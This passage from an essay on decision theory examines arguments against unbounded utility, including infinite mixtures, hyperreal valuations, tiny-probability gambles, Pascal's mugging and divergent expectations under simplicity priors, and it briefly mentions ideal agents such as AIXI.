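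On its own, the rule leaves many options unranked. For example, it does not rank X₁ for certain against a half chance of X₂ and X₀ otherwise. The sure thing is more likely to reach the level of X₁, and the gamble is more likely to reach the level of X₂, so neither dominates. Someone who ranks lotteries by this rule alone does not have the chain of comparisons that Christiano's proofs start from. They give up the premise of unbounded utility but satisfy all of his dominance rules. This holds even for infinite mixtures, because if every part of one mixture stochastically dominates the matching part of another, the first mixture dominates the second.

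Tarsney makes the rule decide more choices by adding background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about how much value the world contains apart from the effects of your choice. Suppose you care about the total, and there is a 0.001 chance that the background amount lies in any particular one-unit stretch. A sure gain of 1 unit lifts the total past a given threshold if the background amount is within 1 unit below it, which has probability 0.001. An even chance of gaining 3 units lifts the total past the threshold with probability 1/2 × 0.003 = 0.0015, so the gamble gives a better chance of reaching it. If this is true of every threshold, which requires the background probabilities to tail off slowly at the extremes, then the gamble stochastically dominates the sure gain.

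Tarsney proves that with enough background uncertainty, an option with a higher expected value dominates its rival. More uncertainty is needed when the higher expected value depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, so we are often free to decline such gambles.

However, background uncertainty cannot restore Christiano's chain. His X₁ and X₂ are complete outcomes that already include the background, so no separate background uncertainty remains. A believer in unbounded utility has to add a preference for the half chance at every step of the chain. This preference is compatible with stochastic dominance, but anyone who adds it must break the rules for infinite mixtures.

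### Infinite numbers as utilities

If the expected utility of a St. Petersburg ticket is just "infinity", then so is that of a 50% chance of a ticket, and we can't use expected utility to tell which is better. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, proposes using hyperreal numbers instead. Infinite hyperreals behave much like ordinary numbers. Halving one gives a smaller infinite hyperreal, and subtracting 7 from one makes it smaller by 7.

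We can represent a hyperreal as an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … represents 5. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω, which is larger than any ordinary number because the sequence eventually exceeds every constant sequence. Arithmetic works term by term.

To value the St. Petersburg lottery, Ord moves up the utility scale one unit at a time and keeps a running total. The lottery has no prize at 1, so the total starts at 0. The prize at 2 has probability 1/2, so it adds 1. The prizes at 4, 8 and each later power of 2 also add 1, so the totals run 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and so on. The nth total is log₂ n, rounded down, so the lottery's value, V, is log₂ ω, rounded down.

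A 50% chance of a ticket halves every probability and therefore every total, so its value is V/2. A ticket is therefore better than a 50% chance of one, as the intermediate mixtures principle requires. V is infinite but much smaller than ω, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of something worth ω is better than a St. Petersburg ticket.

The value depends on the order in which we add the terms, as Ord acknowledges. If we add them toss by toss, as in the usual calculation, each toss contributes 1, so the running totals are 1, 2, 3, … and the lottery is worth ω instead of V. Going up the utility scale is also awkward, because doubling every prize makes the value 2V − 2 instead of 2V. This happens because each contribution now comes later in the count.

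Adding one unit to every prize should clearly improve the lottery. The prizes become 3, 5, 9 and so on. By level 8, the new lottery's total is 2.75 and the original's is 3. By level 9, the new total is 3.875 and the original's is still 3. The original is ahead again at level 16 and behind at level 17, and the order keeps reversing forever.

We need an ultrafilter to decide which of two such sequences is the larger number. An ultrafilter is a rule that classes some sets of positions as large, and it must class either any given set or its complement as large. One number is bigger than another if its sequence is ahead on a large set of positions. Many ultrafilters exist, but nobody can fully specify one, so the choice is arbitrary. If the powers of two form a large set, adding a unit to every prize makes the lottery worse. Ord counts a claim as indeterminate if it is true on some ultrafilters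 and false on others. He also suggests adding up the contributions by probability, from the worst results to the best, which would prevent the added unit from making the lottery worse.

Christiano's theorems hold whatever numbers an agent uses, so Ord's theory must violate one of their premises. S shows that it violates weak outcome-lottery dominance. If we count outwards from zero in both directions, the running total for S still alternates between 0 and values that approach 1. Depending on the ultrafilter, S is worth either 0 or infinitesimally less than 1. Either way, S is worse than X₁, even though it is a mixture of lotteries that are all at least as good as X₁. The theory keeps transitivity and intermediate mixtures because it ranks lotteries by numbers that average correctly in finite mixtures.

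No outcome is exactly as good as the St. Petersburg lottery, and this is a problem for richer number systems too. Russell and Isaacs conclude from it that no utility of any kind, hyperreal or not, can be assigned to the lottery, because a guaranteed outcome with that utility would have to be exactly as good.

They show that someone can consider a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park and still obey the Countable Sure Thing Principle, so they don't object to infinite values as such. But the principle rules out an endless series of options, each at least twice as good as the last.

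Ord accepts that the argument counts against his theory. Someone who valued the ticket at V would be willing to exchange a guaranteed outcome worth V for it, even though they knew they would regret the exchange. He could avoid this by saying that no guaranteed outcome is worth V or any similarly small infinity, but he needs such values for infinite futures. For example, he values a future with one unit of good at times 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever at the square root of ω, rounded down. His best guess is that we should abandon this version of the sure-thing principle in infinite contexts.

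### Giving up probabilities

Christiano does not think it crazy to give up the strict dominance rule used in his first proof. He finds it much more surprising to give up the weak rule, which compares a mixture with a single outcome. If someone committed to unbounded utility has reached that point, he would rather they stop defining preferences over probability distributions at all, though he admits this may be too drastic.

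This would block the proofs, which assume that an agent ranks a lottery the same way however it is described. If our uncertainty had more structure than a list of probabilities, the two ways of pairing the outcomes in S might represent different states of uncertainty. An agent could then rank one of them no higher than X₀ and the other at least as high as X₁ without contradicting itself.

A commenter suggested representing beliefs as a sequence of lotteries, each with finitely many outcomes, that approach an infinite lottery. An agent could then value two sequences differently even if both approach the same infinite lottery. Christiano did not find this especially compelling. He asked what about a person's state of knowledge determines which sequence represents it, and whether any sensible preferences exist over this larger set of options. The commenter conceded that the sequences were an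 ugly hack and that it was unclear how to mix two of them.

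## Bounding utility, or excluding the lotteries that cause trouble

Anyone who wants to keep both probabilities and dominance can say that value has an upper and a lower limit. Christiano calls this by far the easiest way out, and it removes every contradiction in his two posts.

Suppose every outcome has a utility between −100 and 100. Then every lottery, even one with infinitely many outcomes, has an expected utility in that range, and the order in which its terms are added doesn't matter. The expected utility of an infinite mixture is the average of its parts' expected utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If every part gets better, the mixture does too, and if every part is at least as good as X, the mixture is too. An agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility therefore satisfies all of Christiano's dominance rules, as well as transitivity and intermediate mixtures.

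Christiano is less sure that we are free to "reject" unbounded utility, since it describes what someone prefers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong, had made this objection years earlier, in reply to an argument that people with unbounded utility can be led into an endless series of bets that is sure to lose. "The utility function is not up for grabs," he wrote. He loves life without any upper limit, and he did not think a theorem about betting was a reason to change that.

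One commenter on Christiano's first post replied that you can easily say "I have unbounded utility" even if that doesn't describe how you make decisions. Christiano compares believers in unbounded utility to someone who strongly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. He gives roughly even odds that they are in the same position and that no philosophical progress will help them. I think Yudkowsky is right that tidiness is a poor reason to change your values. But most people who value life without limit also think that improving every part of a gamble improves the gamble. That is a preference too, and they can't keep both for all lotteries.

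### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate a drawback of bounded utility with a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night. Someone with bounded utility would avoid this by refusing one of the trades, even though each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%.

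Each trade looks excellent, but accepting all of them looks terrible. If you accept every trade and your preferences are transitive, you are reckless. If you refuse at some point however many years the devil offers, you are timid. Otherwise, your preferences are not transitive, because you consider each ticket better than the one before but do not consider the last better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of these three features, whatever good is at stake. They mostly leave non-transitivity aside.

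For someone who maximises expected utility, timidity is the same as having an upper limit on utility. Suppose their utility is the bounded function from the start of this report, so that n extra years are worth n divided by (n + 1 billion). They accept the first twelve trades and then hold a 98.8% chance of a trillion years, which are worth 0.999 on a scale that never reaches 1. Reducing the probability by another 0.1% would now lose more expected utility than any number of extra years could add, so they turn down the thirteenth trade whatever the payoff. I don't find that so bad, but timidity has stranger consequences.

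If utility is bounded, the value of what we do here depends on how much good already exists elsewhere. Suppose we could greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. If enough wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, utility is already close to its upper limit, and helping these people adds almost none.

Timid theories that don't mention a limit have the same problem. Suppose another galaxy contains n happy lives with probability p, whatever we do. We can either create n lives here with a tiny probability q, in a case where the other galaxy is empty, or create N lives here with probability p, in the case where it is inhabited. Timidity implies that for some values of n, N, p and q, the second option is no better, even though it offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability.

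Beckstead and Thomas also describe a choice between two gambles on a fair coin. On heads, the first gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life and the second gives you 10⁸⁰. On tails, the first gives you an hour of misery and the second gives you an hour and one second. If 10¹⁰ happy years already take you very close to the upper limit on utility, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years, and you should choose the first gamble. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so we can't blame our reaction on being bad at thinking about tiny chances.

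A limit on how bad things can be is even harder to accept, because further years of misery don't seem to matter less and less. Bounded utility can also still favor long shots. In a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a horrific past, an action that helps a few people only if the past was horrific can be better than one that helps everyone if it was not. This is because, if the past was good, the world is already so near the upper limit that helping everyone adds very little utility.

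Recklessness also conflicts with plausible principles. A reckless agent can find a prize x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than some starting good x₀, then a prize x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁, and so on. Suppose a lottery gives x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8 and so on. It is at least as good as a 1/8 chance of x₃ and nothing otherwise, which is better than x₂. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the lottery is better than each of its own prizes. This violates the rule that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. The agent can avoid the violation only by denying that one lottery is at least as good as another whenever it is sure to turn out at least as well. The argument assumes transitivity but not expected utility theory, so switching to another theory of risk does not help.

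Moral uncertainty raises another difficulty for the case for boundedness. Suppose you think value is probably bounded but give some credence to a theory on which it is unbounded. Many philosophers would handle moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by maximising expected utility. If you do this and always prefer an option that all your theories prefer, your utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, and a sum with one unbounded term is normally unbounded. You would then be reckless even if you were nearly certain that recklessness is wrong. Beckstead and Thomas allow that this may be an objection to treating moral uncertainty this way, and I would read it that way too.

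### Allowing fewer lotteries

Several commenters on Christiano's posts wanted to keep unbounded utility and give up his assumption that an agent has preferences over every possible lottery. In their view, unbounded utility is harmless as long as extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are unlikely enough. For example, a lottery that gives a world of n happy lives with probability 1/2ⁿ has no upper limit on its prizes, but its expected number of lives is 2.

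An agent could consider only lotteries whose expected utility converges to the same finite number regardless of the order in which its terms are summed. Mixing finitely many of these lotteries, or conditioning one on an event of nonzero probability, gives another lottery of the same kind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires only finite mixtures. Dominance also holds for any infinite mixture the agent considers, because the mixture's expected utility is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts. But the agent must deny that every infinite mixture of acceptable lotteries is acceptable. For example, a world with 2 lives for certain is an acceptable lottery, as is one with 4, 8 and so on, but the St. Petersburg lottery that mixes them is not.

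Other commenters would allow only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Christiano asked what unbounded utility would then mean, since any finite list of outcomes has a best one. If it means that you might face any of infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many outcomes, then your parents' choices about how to raise you had infinitely many possible outcomes, because they affected which decisions you would face. He also said he could start listing ways the universe might be and never have to stop. The commenter who had defended the restriction took this as a reason to lean away from it.

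Christiano has two replies to the more generous restriction. First, we have intuitions about St. Petersburg lotteries even if nobody could ever face one, and learning that they are impossible doesn't make contradictory intuitions about them trustworthy. More importantly, he thinks our beliefs about the size of the future are already like a St. Petersburg lottery. He suggests there may be a 5% chance that a civilisation can last extraordinarily long by using almost no energy irreversibly, in which case it might contain over 10¹⁰⁰ times more happy lives than we would otherwise expect. There may also be a 5% chance that every possible set of physical constants is realised somewhere, which would multiply the total again. Once we accept one such factor, another seems less implausible.

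The commenter he was debating was unconvinced, objecting that we can't affect the parts of the universe we can't reach, that errors build up in any computer that runs for long enough, and that the really enormous numbers would require overturning known physics. Christiano's argument, as I have given it so far, also has a gap. Finitely many hypotheses with finite populations give a finite expected population, however large. For the expectation to diverge, there must be infinitely many hypotheses, with populations that grow at least as fast as the probabilities shrink.

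### Short descriptions of enormous futures

Solomonoff induction, a standard idealised method of forming beliefs, produces such a series. It treats each computer program as a hypothesis about the world and gives it a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of length. This sensibly favours simple hypotheses, but a short program can describe a gigantic world.

The draft note *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* gives the simple example of a program that reproduces everything you have observed and then simulates a long, happy human life f(m) times, where f is some fast-growing function. Your observations can't count against this hypothesis, because the program reproduces them. Storing them takes a huge number of bits, but the same number for every m. Specifying m takes about log₂ m bits, so the prior probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/m. (It falls slightly faster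 in a strict version, since the program must mark where the number ends.) If f(m) is 2ᵐ, going from m = 1 to m = 1,000 makes the hypothesis about a thousand times less likely and the number of lives about 10³⁰⁰ times larger. The expected number of happy lives therefore diverges whatever you decide to do.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, shows that the problem extends beyond that particular function. He considers an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis compatible with its data, and he assumes that some computable function bounds these probabilities from below. If the agent's utility function is also computable, its expected utilities converge only if utility is bounded.

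The proof uses a quantity B(n), the largest output that any of the first n programs produces on a given input. B(n) is uncomputable, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program, we can construct a hypothesis, compatible with all the data, in which the agent gets at least as much utility as the program's output. The probability of that hypothesis has a computable lower bound, so it can't shrink fast enough to offset the growth of B(n). Infinitely many terms in the sum therefore have absolute value at least 1, and the sum can't converge.

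De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends this to an agent that acts and observes over time. If the agent's utility is unbounded in both directions, every policy has an undefined expected utility. His ways to avoid this include considering fewer hypotheses and using an uncomputable utility function. The theorem also assumes that utility depends on the agent's perceptions, and he notes that it could depend on the world itself instead. This last option looks weak to me, because the example with simulated lives counts lives in the world and its expected utility still diverges. De Blanc suggests that bounded utility may be the simplest answer.

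Pascal's mugging uses the same mismatch to extract money. A stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm 3↑↑↑3 people if you refuse. In this notation 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3³, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes. He is almost certainly lying. But the threat takes one sentence to describe, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it a probability far higher than one in 3↑↑↑3. If utility is proportional to the number of people, you should pay. The problem arises even without a mugger, because you can think up such threats yourself. If utility is bounded, the harm has a maximum, and a low enough probability makes it negligible.

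Some people propose a leverage penalty instead. In a world of N people, very few can determine what happens to everyone, so perhaps the chance that you are one of them is about 1/N. If we multiply the probability of any hypothesis on which you affect N people by 1/N, this cancels the N in the stakes. Each hypothesis then contributes no more than its original prior probability to the expected utility, so the sum converges.

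Christiano doubts that this solves his problem, which concerns how much whole universes matter, not how much influence one person has. If a universe can contain one person whose decision affects 3↑↑↑3 people, another can contain 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations who all think alike. When one of them decides what to have for lunch, the others decide the same, so the stakes are just as large although nobody is in a special position. He adds that we came to believe that 10¹⁰⁰ future people might depend on what we do now, and he sees no reason similar evidence could not point to a far larger number. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* also objects that the penalty does nothing about hypotheses full of beings who can suffer but never make decisions, because it works by counting people who might have been in your position.

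### A model of the far future

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from cosmology, which addresses the objection that nobody really uses Solomonoff induction. He imagines that life spreads into many separate clusters, such as settled galaxies. The expansion of the universe eventually carries them so far apart that no disaster can spread from one to another. Each cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as great a chance of founding a new one. Total value is proportional to the number of years that all the clusters last, and it may be positive or negative.

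To represent the result he uses a simpler distribution, the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value v is

a / (b + |v|√|v|)

for some positive constants a and b. To get the expected value, we multiply by v and add up over all values. For large v the product shrinks only like 1/√v, which is too slow for the total to stay finite. The good outcomes contribute positive infinity and the bad ones negative infinity, so the expected value is undefined. Every possible outcome is finite all the same.

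Wilkinson calls the model very speculative, but his argument requires only that the model's probability is not zero. If you mix even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the Aquila game with anything else, the mixture has no expected value either. Someone who ranks options by expected value alone then can't say that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing, or that two breakfast cereals are equally good.

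The tail of the distribution is this heavy only if clusters establish new ones exactly as fast as they die out, which would be quite a coincidence. If they die out slightly faster, the expected number of cluster-years from a single founding cluster is 1 divided by the gap between the two rates, which is finite. But we don't know the gap, and if our uncertainty about it is spread evenly down to zero, the average of 1 divided by the gap is infinite. The expected number of cluster-years is then infinite even without the coincidence.

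A physical limit on total value would make the expected value finite but not much more useful. In a version of the Aquila game that leans towards good outcomes, raising the limit by a factor of 100 raises the expected value by a factor of about 10. The expected value would depend mostly on where the limit is, which we know very little about.

One way to avoid the problem is to give less weight to each extra unit of value at the extremes, which can work even if utility is unbounded. If utility grows like the cube root of value, the Aquila game has a finite expected utility, but the sum still diverges under a simplicity prior. Wilkinson prefers to keep value as it is and extend expected value theory with a stronger rule for comparing such distributions. That rule may rank the options, but it can't satisfy all of Christiano's premises at once.

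### Using expected value in practice

Christiano says he became unhappy with unbounded utility because he could not get coherent answers about faster technological progress or about how bad it would be if an unaligned AI took over the world, rather than because of impossibility theorems.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a civilisation gets exponential returns on the resources it gathers early on. Settling space faster might then make the future 1% better, or 100% better if this possibility is so large that it dominates the expectation, in which case we should hurry. But there may also be a 20% chance that the universe is vastly larger than we can see and full of civilisations like ours. If that possibility dominates, avoiding extinction matters more than speed. A hypothesis with larger stakes can overturn any answer, just as regrouping the St. Petersburg lottery can make it look better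 than itself.

For now, Christiano advises using a theory that is not fanatical about big universes. On this theory, we should weigh each kind of universe by how likely it is, without giving big ones extra weight for their size, but still prefer more flourishing lives within any one universe. If two equally simple universes contain 10²⁰ and 10³⁰ people, he might care twice as much about the larger one, or hardly more at all, but not 10¹⁰ times as much. A life therefore counts for less in a larger universe, so its value depends on distant events, which Beckstead and Thomas object to. Christiano tentatively accepts this dependence. He expects that even someone who finds a better way to keep unbounded utility will give similar advice.

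I think this is a reasonable working rule, because the alternative gives no stable advice on these questions. Most decisions don't need it. If you are wondering whether the shop has milk, you can compare a few outcomes of ordinary size and use expected utility as usual.

### Ideal agents

People who study ideal agents often appeal to coherence theorems, which show that an agent satisfying certain rules must maximise expected utility. The best known, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, allows unbounded utility when there are infinitely many possible outcomes but each lottery has only finitely many. For example, someone who values worlds in proportion to the number of happy lives in them satisfies all its conditions. But if we extend independence to infinite mixtures, as Russell and Isaacs do, and keep continuity, utility must be bounded. So whether an ideal agent can have unbounded utility depends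 on whether the rules of rationality cover infinite mixtures.

A more recent theorem does not settle this. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post from April 2026, considers agents whose choices depend only on the lotteries available to them. If such an agent always chooses a successor that would act as it would, then it must maximise expected utility, though it may use further utility functions to break ties. But the proof works only in a finite number of dimensions, and the post assumes a single finite set of outcomes. One of these outcomes must be the best, so utility is bounded from the start.

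An agent that assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis has no such finite list. De Blanc has in mind agents like AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal AI. If AIXI had an unbounded computable utility function, its expected utilities would not converge, so it could not choose by comparing them.
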